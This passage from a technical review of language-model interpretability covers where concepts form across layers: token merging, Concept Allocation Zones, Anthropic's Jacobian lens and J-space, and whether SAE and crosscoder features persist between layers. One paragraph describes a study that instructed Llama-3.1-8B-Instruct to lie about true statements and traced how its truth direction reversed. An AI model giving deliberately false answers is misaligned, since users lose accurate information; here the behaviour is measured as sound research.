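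The damage could also come from giving the later layers input in a form they have never received. Three controls on models fine-tuned for the task tested this possibility. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the four merging methods, with the merge at 25% of the model's depth.

| Intervention | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-3B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the tokens of each word | 67.4% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
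| Same, with vector lengths restored | 58.5% | 67.1% | 95.0% |
| Merge random groups of tokens | 23.8% | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Merge each word, then repeat the result to keep the sequence length | 21.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

They argue that the damage reflects linguistic structure rather than unfamiliar input, because random groups did worse than real words. The comparison does show that fragments of the same word are easier to combine than unrelated tokens, which is a sign that the model has begun to treat words as units. But it doesn't explain why merging the fragments of a real word still does harm.

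The last control suggests the opposite. The later layers receive the same merged vectors as in the first row, only repeated, so no meaning is lost. Accuracy still falls by 46 to 83 points, so the format alone can evidently ruin performance.

The 100% row of the Qwen results supports the same conclusion. By the last layer, the model has practically finished combining the words of the definition. Averaging phrases there still causes a 62-point drop, while keeping each phrase's last token causes a drop of only 2, probably because averaging mixes other vectors into the final position, from which the model makes its prediction. A merge near the top also has fewer layers left to disrupt, so damage would tend to shrink with depth even if composition had no effect.

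It is harder to explain why Llama's performance collapses when only the last token of each word is kept. The collapse suggests that later layers use more than that token, even though it can hold enough information to identify the word. Merging tokens also changes the distances between positions, which attention in these models depends on. Constituent-Aware Pooling therefore gives good evidence that later layers rely on separate tokens, but weak evidence about when the meaning of a word or phrase first becomes available.

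### Several peaks for one concept

Instead of disrupting the model, one can follow how well a concept stands out at each layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, did this for seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility, in 35 models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written pairs of contrasting texts. The main measure at layer l is

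S(l) = distance between the two groups' average vectors / typical spread within a group

S is high when, for example, credible and non-credible texts form two well-separated clusters at the final token. Henry also tracked how fast S changes from layer to layer ("velocity") and how much of the total variation lies along a single direction ("coherence"). That direction may not be the one that separates the groups, so coherence means little unless S is also high.

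Many of the curves had several peaks, whereas a steady build-up would give one peak or a continuous rise. Henry cut each curve at the valleys between its peaks and called the pieces Concept Allocation Zones. On average, there were 2.2 zones per concept in each model. In the 32-layer OPT-2.7B, causation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23. Where a concept had a shallow and a deep peak, the directions that separated the two groups of texts at the two depths were quite different, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41. The model may have formed two distinct features or gradually rotated one.

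The number of zones depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry required a peak to stand out by only 0.5% of the curve's maximum. That threshold produced ten zones for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, while a 10% threshold produced seven, one per concept. The cuts divide the whole network, so every layer belongs to some zone, and a single zone can cover all 48 layers, as it does for causation in GPT-2 XL.

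Evidence that the peaks matter to the model's computation is weak. Removing the separating direction at a peak reduces S in later layers, but S is computed from the distance along that direction, so the test is partly circular, as Henry acknowledges. In a pilot that measured next-token predictions instead, removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at matched control layers.

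Henry had also published seven predictions in advance, and the data confirmed none of them. One was that shallow peaks would reflect individual words and deep peaks would reflect how those words combine in context. That would mean the shallow directions were closer than the deep ones to the input embeddings of relevant words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The average cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both depths.

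## The middle layers where concepts become available for reasoning and report

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to work out "spider" first, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A probe can find the layers where "spider" is readable, but it can't tell us whether the concept is in a form that the next step of reasoning can use, or that the model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic looked for concepts in that form, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them in a long band of middle layers. (The "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few contents available to many processes at once.)

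### The Jacobian lens

Whereas the logit lens ignores the layers that remain, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what they would do to the vector:

1. Add a small vector δ to the stream at layer l and position t. The change spreads upwards, and attention also carries it to later positions t′.
2. As long as δ is small, the final vector at t′ changes by roughly the Jacobian times δ. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t), which records how much each number at the top changes per unit of change in each number at layer l.
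3. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, average over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

4. Apply this matrix to a vector, then normalise and unembed as usual:

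J-lens of h(l) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h(l))), where W is the unembedding matrix

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when J(l) is the identity matrix. The difference matters when later layers change where a feature is stored. Suppose the stream has three numbers and the unembedding takes the score for "region" from the second. After layer 1 the stream is (2, 0, 1), with the feature still in the first number, and layer 2 moves it to the second. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "region" a score of 0 after layer 1, while the J-lens gives it a score of 2 because the Jacobian of layer 2 includes the move.

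The tuned lens also corrects for drift, but it tends to skip ahead to the final prediction. On a prompt that leads from "color" through "Mars" to "red", the J-lens showed all three in order, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the layers. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but on questions with an unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

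*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from the open model Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but ready-made lenses are available for testing more prompts on dozens of open models.

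### A sum of a few words

The J-lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the stream at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough directions could reproduce practically any vector. The Anthropic team therefore defined J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of only a few lens directions, with no negative weights:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

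An algorithm searches for the directions and weights that come closest to h. Their sum is the J-space component of h, and the remainder lies outside J-space. (J-space is not a subspace in the usual mathematical sense, because the sum of two vectors in it may need up to 2k directions.)

The limit of 25 comes from adding lens directions at each layer until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The count was near zero through the first third of the network, then rose to a plateau of about 25 in the median case. Even at the plateau, the selected directions explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random ones.

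An experiment with lists of 80 words shows that 25 directions don't represent 25 separate ideas. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens across all layers of the band, and only one or two at a single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. The model seems to represent a category by activating the directions of its members. When a list switched from one category to another, the old category's words disappeared within a few items.

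### Where the band begins and ends

The study sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. Several measures change around layer 38 and again around layer 92.

| Measure | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of similarities among the lens directions | One group of similar layers | A second, long group | A third, small group |
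| How sharply scores peak on a few tokens | Close to random | Sharply | Less sharply |
| Whether the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Hardly more than chance | Much more than chance | Falls towards chance |
| Match with the model's own next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |

The third measure is the most informative about meaning because a topic can last for many positions, whereas a lens that showed only the current or next word would change its top token at almost every position.

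In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then changed in the last few layers to "edly", the next fragment to be written. Steps of a calculation can also appear in order in the middle layers. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" in Claude Opus 4.5, the top token was 21 at around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later, while 49 became the top token only in the final layers.

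These measures all depend on the same lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sampling only 25 layers also makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and the transition is more gradual in some models.

### Two countries in one embedding

One experiment looked for a change near layer 38 without using the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input embeddings of two countries, A and B:

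e = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, increased α from 0 to 1, and recorded the stream at the blended position at every layer. Then they measured how far the vector had moved along the line from pure B to pure A at that layer:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so the stream held roughly the same mixture as the input. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at a threshold α.

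An average share of 0.5 at the threshold could mean that every trial was undecided, or that half the trials had settled on each country. In early layers, the shares for individual trials clustered around 0.5. By halfway up the model, the shares were mostly near 0 or 1 in the part of the vector along the two countries' lens directions, but many trials were still undecided in the rest of the vector. By the middle of the band, the trials had split into two groups in both parts.

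The settling is gradual, however. The range of α over which the share climbs from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so much of the change comes before the band begins. Input embeddings already place related names near each other, and an early vector that tracks the mixture still contains information about both countries, so the result doesn't mean that the country's meaning enters at layer 38. By that layer, the representation has settled on one of the two. Ordinary text never contains such blends, so it is unclear whether a word like "bank" goes through the same process at the same depth.

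*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited responses by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache had read an early draft without this experiment and proposed a test of this kind, because their theory predicts all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. They accept the new result as evidence of a quick transition but think the figure of 25 concepts is inflated, because several tokens often describe one object or scene.

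### Which part of a concept's vector has the effect

To measure how much of a concept lies in J-space, the Anthropic team prompted the model with "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the residual stream just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, with k = 16, accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance.

They then compared the two parts by swapping concepts. In the first test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. If it was about to say "Soccer", they removed the stream's component along the vector for soccer and added an equally large one along the vector for rugby. The second test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. They represented the intermediate concept with a probe built from other prompts that implied it. The J-space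 component explained about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

| What the experimenters swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | Answer changes to fit the new intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

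The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second is more surprising, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8", and that the swaps didn't work simply because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

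The last row of the table reports a test of whether a concept can get back into J-space. When the remainder is changed, later layers might work out the new concept and write it in J-space form. To prevent this, the experimenters held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, at every position and layer. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so most of the effect had depended on later layers converting the information. The model can evidently rebuild a verbal form of a concept from another form.

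The model's weights help explain why such a small component has so much influence. Within the band, MLP blocks amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions.

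The model can use a concept in this form for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such questions, the ordinary swap worked in 76 of 192 trials and a double-strength swap in 101. Success varied with the kind of concept, with ordinary swaps working in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the lens beforehand.

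### The same information in two forms

When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among its top lens tokens regardless of the task. After the experimenters replaced this with "French", the model identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

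Some information enters J-space only when a task requires it. To break lines at the right width, the model must track how many characters a line contains. When it was only continuing a text, no number tokens appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the line length, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

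Another experiment separated the two forms more directly. The researchers removed the J-space component from a probe for tense. Past-tense sentences strongly activated this probe, while the word "past" remained far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, the word rose in the ranking and the probe's activation barely changed. The grammatical property and its verbal label are therefore at least partly separate in the stream. A feature can be present and useful well before a layer makes its name available, and in some tasks the name never becomes available.

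### What the model can do without J-space

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer.

Even under the heaviest ablation, Sonnet 4.5 scored close to normal on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding the odd one out, and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, open trivia questions and sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on math word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps held the intermediate results.

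The team interprets the pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The pattern may also reflect the form of the answers. Most tasks on which performance held up involve choosing an option or copying from the prompt, while most of those on which it dropped require the model to generate its own wording. Sparing the most likely next tokens would not fully protect a word the model planned to use later in the answer.

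A more targeted ablation shows that a concept can have different functions at different layers within the band. In one example, a sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country. But across 63 such items, removing the implied word's direction at these layers made the model about five times as likely to say that word when it was supposed to name something else. Removing it at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The early representation seems to help the model recognise which word to avoid, while the late one seems to help it produce the word.

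### What the lens may miss

The lens can show only words that the tokenizer stores as a single token, so "photosynthesis" appears at best as "phot". All 48 number swaps failed, which may mean that the model represents small numbers along other directions. To get around the single-token limit, the Anthropic team built the template lens from the average stream just before each of about 12,700 common words. It handled words of one to four tokens about equally well, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer too early. Neither the original lens nor the template lens shows how concepts fit together, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" would not show who bit whom.

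The empty early layers are a more serious problem for locating where meaning enters. The Anthropic team does not know whether the first third of the network lacks content that the model could verbalise or whether the lens fails to read it. At those depths, the lens directions span a small part of the stream's dimensions, so they can't separate many concepts. Averaging could also contribute, because if an early feature makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the effects cancel in J(l), even if the feature matters in each context.

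Some meaning is probably present that early, because in other models the first few layers already combine the pieces of split words and link "lamb" to the adjective that determines its meaning. The band is better evidence of when many later components can use a concept than of when the concept first appears.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines the Jacobians that go into the average. They are largest when the source and target positions are the same or close together, and for a few positions that appear as horizontal or vertical lines on a map of all pairs. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the largest Jacobians. It also proposes leaving out pairs whose source and target positions are the same, to separate lasting concepts from predictions about the next few tokens. Such a filter might make weak content easier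 to read, but it could also discard small but widespread effects.

### One workspace or many accessible concepts

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who also contributed to the commentary, accept that some representations are unusually accessible but are less sure that these form a single system. Concepts used in arithmetic and concepts used in fiction might reach later layers by separate routes and have little influence on one another. The lens would still group them, because it selects directions by their effect on future words. This selection could also partly explain why lens directions have wide influence. They find the evidence for shared mechanisms, such as the specialised attention heads, suggestive but inconclusive, and note that nobody yet knows how a concept enters J-space.

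Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate concepts and that J-space approximates it. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has already retrieved several facts at "Jordan", including "basketball". Many later computations may use that concept, so it makes sense for the model to represent it with one consistent direction. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but could plausibly appear later, so a lens that averages over later positions can find it more easily. Nanda is less persuaded by the finer details of the layer bands and expects some of them not to hold in other models.

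With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda tested this on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens made from only 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

- The layers again fell into groups, but less cleanly, with four or five overlapping bands in place of three.
- Swapping lens directions had a weak effect in the expected direction on which item the model named.
- The lens found intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors, and swaps in the multilingual prompts changed the answers.
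- The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities.
- On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result may have a simpler explanation. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly that for "France" plus a "capital of" direction, then swapping France for China also moves the model from Paris towards Beijing, even if the model didn't reason in two steps. In Claude, the earlier effect of intermediate swaps is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were so easy that they couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

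Qwen's vocabulary also has single tokens for some longer Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found such tokens in the lens at ambiguous sentences. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. Steering the model away from the directions for these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, so the directions may help it identify what kind of text it is reading. However, removing them had little effect, and steering can disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

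## Whether the same feature is carried forward from layer to layer

A concept such as "spider" can stay readable through many middle layers. One block may have written a vector that later blocks left unchanged, or different layers may hold different vectors with the same meaning. The first possibility seems more natural because each block only adds to the residual stream. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) initially expected a feature to switch on at a token position and stay active at later layers. Their results differed from this expectation, as did those of much later work, although the tools account for some of the disagreement.

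### A fixed write in a growing stream

Even if no block cancels a feature, it makes up a smaller share of the residual stream with depth, because the stream's vectors get longer. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the length of a typical vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Lawson and colleagues also found growth in the models they examined, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes this growth as well known in transformers that normalise before each block.

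Suppose a block writes a vector of length w when the stream has length H, and the stream then grows by a factor g at each layer. After n more layers, the length of that write relative to the stream is

(w / H) · g⁻ⁿ

A write of length 5 in a stream of length 100 starts at 5% of the stream's length. With g = 1.045, that share halves about every 16 layers and falls to 1.3% after 30. The relative length matters because normalisation makes the next block's computation depend far more on the stream's direction than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. A block 30 layers later therefore receives the feature at about a quarter of its original strength, unless its own weights compensate.

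Writing larger outputs in later layers may be a substitute for deleting earlier ones. To cancel a vector v, a block would have to write −v at the right scale, but normalisation has removed the scale from its input. Making each new output a little larger has a similar effect and doesn't require knowing that scale. The weights of GPT-2 XL are consistent with this idea, since the matrices that determine what its attention heads write grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs. But in a few open models the norm of the residual stream falls over some layers, so these models seem able to cancel earlier outputs.

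The calculation also assumes that later blocks don't renew the old feature. If a layer's output u is perpendicular to the stream h, the new length is √(‖h‖² + ‖u‖²), and growth of 4.5% requires u to be about 30% as long as h. If u points the same way as h, it only needs to be 4.5% as long. In GPT-2 XL the outputs are too short to produce this growth if they are perpendicular to h, so they must point partly along it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats such correlated writes as a cause of norm growth and proposes an architecture that removes them. So later blocks do seem to renew some old content, though it may be a component that all tokens share rather than anything about a particular word.

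Despite the dilution, writes from far back still matter. When each block in GPT-2 XL can read only what the last k layers wrote, the loss is almost 9 for the smallest k, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. It falls most steeply as k goes from 10 to 25. (Some flattening after that is automatic, because a window of 25 layers already covers everything that the first 25 layers could read.)

### What counts as the same feature

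Researchers need a criterion for deciding whether a feature at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 9. They use three, and each has a typical failure mode.

| Criterion | Measurement | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Cosine similarity between the two features' vectors | A feature that rotates looks like a new one |
| Same activating inputs | Correlation between the two features' strengths over many tokens | Two different features that always occur together look like one |
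| Same causal effect | Remove each feature and compare what changes | A redundant copy can hide the effect |

Direction is the easiest to check because it requires only the dictionaries' weights. But a concept may not have a single direction even within one layer. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied mathematical concepts in two reasoning models built on Qwen. For each concept, Gangloff compared the average vector over texts about it, minus the average over all concepts, with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For concepts with one-token names, the cosines were between −0.08 and 0.11, mostly about what unrelated directions would give. A match between layers could therefore depend on which direction is followed.

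Researchers use the causal criterion least often. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies it to the image model DINOv2, but compares SAEs trained from different random seeds rather than SAEs for different layers. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs of features have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity.

### Matching neighbouring layers

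Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used the second criterion on the smallest GPT-2, with a separate SAE of 24,576 features for each of its 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each feature's strength with that of every feature in the next layer. A feature "passed through" if at least one feature in the next layer correlated with it at 0.95 or more, and "disappeared" otherwise. A feature with no such match in the layer below had "appeared".

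More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers. Some lasted, such as a feature for panic and fear that had a close match in the next layer at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The longest-lasting features may often be simple ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied GPT-2 and Gemma features and found that the pairs with the most similar directions at layers 5 and 6 were overwhelmingly detectors for one token, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott".

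The figures of Balcells and colleagues depend heavily on the correlation threshold. They chose it by binary search, with an experimenter looking at pairs of features and their automatic descriptions and judging whether the two meant the same thing. A lower threshold would have let in pairs that are only related, such as a feature for long number sequences and one for phone numbers, which had a correlation of 0.82. But the descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and were often wrong. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 were described as being about padding and about flat surfaces, when both responded to the word "pad". Such errors make equivalent features look different, which would raise the threshold and therefore the apparent turnover.

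Many features that disappeared probably became part of other features. One feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts, while one at layer 4 responded specifically to evidence in court. Two other features may have combined into a feature for Estonia one layer up. One was for the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonian ones, and both were active almost every time the Estonia feature was.

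A feature could also persist in the stream without an entry in the next layer's dictionary. Balcells and colleagues looked for the old feature's direction in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of it. This rules out one simple explanation, but they would have missed a rotated feature because they checked only the old direction.

Setting a feature to zero and then running the next layer changed the features highly correlated with it more, on average, than those weakly correlated. Such a correlation often reflects a causal link, but the relationship was too loose for the correlation to establish one.

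### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers who train a separate SAE for each layer have to match features across layers afterwards. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by training a single SAE on vectors from all layers, mainly of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each dictionary entry, or "latent", had the same direction at every layer. If a block wrote a feature and later blocks did not change it, the same latent should have stayed active in every later layer.

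The vectors changed fairly little between neighbouring layers, especially in the larger models. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one.

Lawson and colleagues measured the contrast by treating each latent's activity as a distribution over layers. The variance of that distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer only. They then calculated two ratios:

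ratio A = average variance for one latent over all tokens / total variance over all latents

ratio B = average variance for one latent at one token / average variance for one latent over all tokens

Ratio A was between 54% and 88%, and ratio B was roughly between 1% and 10%. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over its depth and a ratio A of 80%, latents that stayed on for three layers in a row would give a ratio B of about 7%, and latents that stayed on for six would give about 31%. So a typical latent switched on at different depths for different tokens, but only briefly each time.

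Part of this brevity may come from the SAE's setup. The SAE kept only the 32 strongest latents for each vector and set the rest to zero, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled the vectors to a standard variance before passing them to it. A feature with a constant length in the stream would therefore have looked weaker at each successive layer, and new features could have pushed it out of the top 32 while it was still in the stream.

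Rotation is another possible cause, since a latent with one fixed direction can't follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first passing the vectors through the tuned lens. This helped very little. Latents stayed active across somewhat more layers at a given token, but ratio A fell to about 40%. However, the tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it may not align a feature's directions across layers if the feature has little to do with the next word.

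### Directions that drift

A crosscoder allows a feature to turn. It is a dictionary with one set of feature strengths z for the whole stack of layers, but with separate encoder and decoder matrices for each layer:

z = ReLU(E₁h(1) + E₂h(2) + … + b)

rebuilt h(l) = D(l) z + b(l)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is one pattern of activation across inputs, and its column in D(l) gives its direction at layer l. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and presented the results as preliminary.

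With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did better than 18 separate SAEs on a combined measure of accuracy and sparsity, so the layers must share a good deal of structure. For most features, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and got shorter on either side, often gradually. Many features had a substantial vector at most or all layers.

The directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted a lot, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents kept nearly the same direction across all the layers where they were active, while others were active throughout the model and changed direction quickly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that these features are "not simply passively relayed via residual connections".

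One possible mechanism is that an MLP seems to write many features again in a different direction. A second crosscoder compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Some of its latents were features found only before the MLP, some were found only in the output, and some were found in both. When a feature was found in both, its two directions were only weakly positively related on average.

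Drift of this kind does not require any deletion. Suppose a feature starts as a vector of length 1, and each later layer adds another vector of length 1 for the same feature, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After n such additions, the cosine between the feature's current direction and its original one is

1 / √(n + 1)

After three additions the cosine similarity is 0.5, although the original vector is still there in full. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the layers cancelled the old vector as they wrote the new one. A probe fitted at the first layer would still work in the first case but fail in the second.

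Drift also appears in measurements that don't use a dictionary. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows the direction between the average vectors of two groups of texts, one with a concept and one without, through Henry's Concept Allocation Zones. The average cosine between the directions at a zone's first and last layers was only 0.285. The direction then settled and, on average, was preserved through the next step. Some of the turning is probably noise, because the direction is hard to estimate at the start of a zone, where the two groups have barely separated. In Gangloff's models, vectors fitted separately at each layer distinguished mathematical concepts best from about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer, so a concept can stay readable for most of the network whether or not its direction is stable.

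Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction from the average vector for false statements to the average for true ones at every layer. The two directions were about the same once the model had separated true from false, but they began to diverge in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The same happened with left and right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

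Yang and colleagues describe this as the model rotating its representation of factuality to produce the required answer. The results fit equally well if later layers represent the answer instead of the fact. An honest model answers "True" to a true statement and a lying one answers "False", so the two directions would be opposite even if no feature rotated. The label "true statement" selects the same inputs throughout, so a method that follows the label can't distinguish a feature that rotates from one that is replaced by another. Copying the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from the lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the directions, as expected under either description.

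### Eight layers by weight, two by dependence

The usual crosscoder evidence that many features span most of the network is misleading, as Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) showed in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four open models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They then measured in two ways how evenly each latent was spread over the eight layers.

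The first uses weights. With N(l) for the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer l,

norm coherence = sum of N(l) over all layers / largest N(l)

The second uses the latent's activation z. Give the crosscoder zeros in place of the vector from layer l, and let S(l) be the average relative change in z:

S(l) = average of |z − z with layer l zeroed| / z

functional coherence = sum of S(l) over all layers / largest S(l)

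Both measures run from 1, when everything is at one layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. The latents had long decoder vectors at nearly every layer, but their activation depended mainly on one or two. (A score of 2 need not mean exactly two layers. If zeroing one layer changes z by 80% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is 1.9.)

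Demou and colleagues blame the design of the standard crosscoder, whose matrices for different layers are unconnected and whose training objective does not penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the matrices for all layers from shared parts. During training it also zeroes each layer's input at random, with 5% probability in the main experiments, so that a latent that relies on one layer sometimes fails. This roughly doubled functional coherence.

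In the fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, the latents that drew on many layers tended to respond to meanings, and those that drew on one tended to respond to characters:

| What the latent responds to | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Short fragments such as "TT" and "BB" | 1.0 | 6.5 |

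These results don't show that the model keeps a typical feature for only two layers, because Demou and colleagues zeroed layers at the crosscoder's input and did not intervene on the model. If a feature is unchanged across all eight layers, a crosscoder can read it from any one of them and ignore the other seven. The feature's functional coherence would then be 1, even though the model had carried it forward perfectly. The long decoder vectors still indicate that the other layers contain something that varies with the latent.

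Functional coherence also depends on the probability of random zeroing, which the experimenters choose. In Pythia-410M, it was about 2 with no zeroing and about 4 with a zeroing probability of 10%, although the model was the same. The scores therefore describe how a dictionary uses the layers, which is only indirectly related to how the model uses them. The correction also may not fully apply to the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, because their training objective penalised the length of the decoder vectors at every layer, whereas Demou and colleagues limited the number of active latents.

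### Old features and new updates

So far, a feature has either continued or not. Feature-flow graphs also ask which block it came from. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, built them for Gemma-2-2B. They took a feature from the stream after a layer and looked for the feature with the most similar direction in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. This gives four cases:

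- Only the earlier stream has a similar feature, so the layer probably just passed it on.
- The earlier stream and a block's output both have one, so the block probably processed an existing feature.
- Only a block's output has one, so the feature is probably new.
- Nothing is similar, and direction can't explain where the feature came from.

They sorted features by which of these candidates were active at the same token, and the share in each group varied with depth. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor. From about layer 16 of 26, more and more came from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone.

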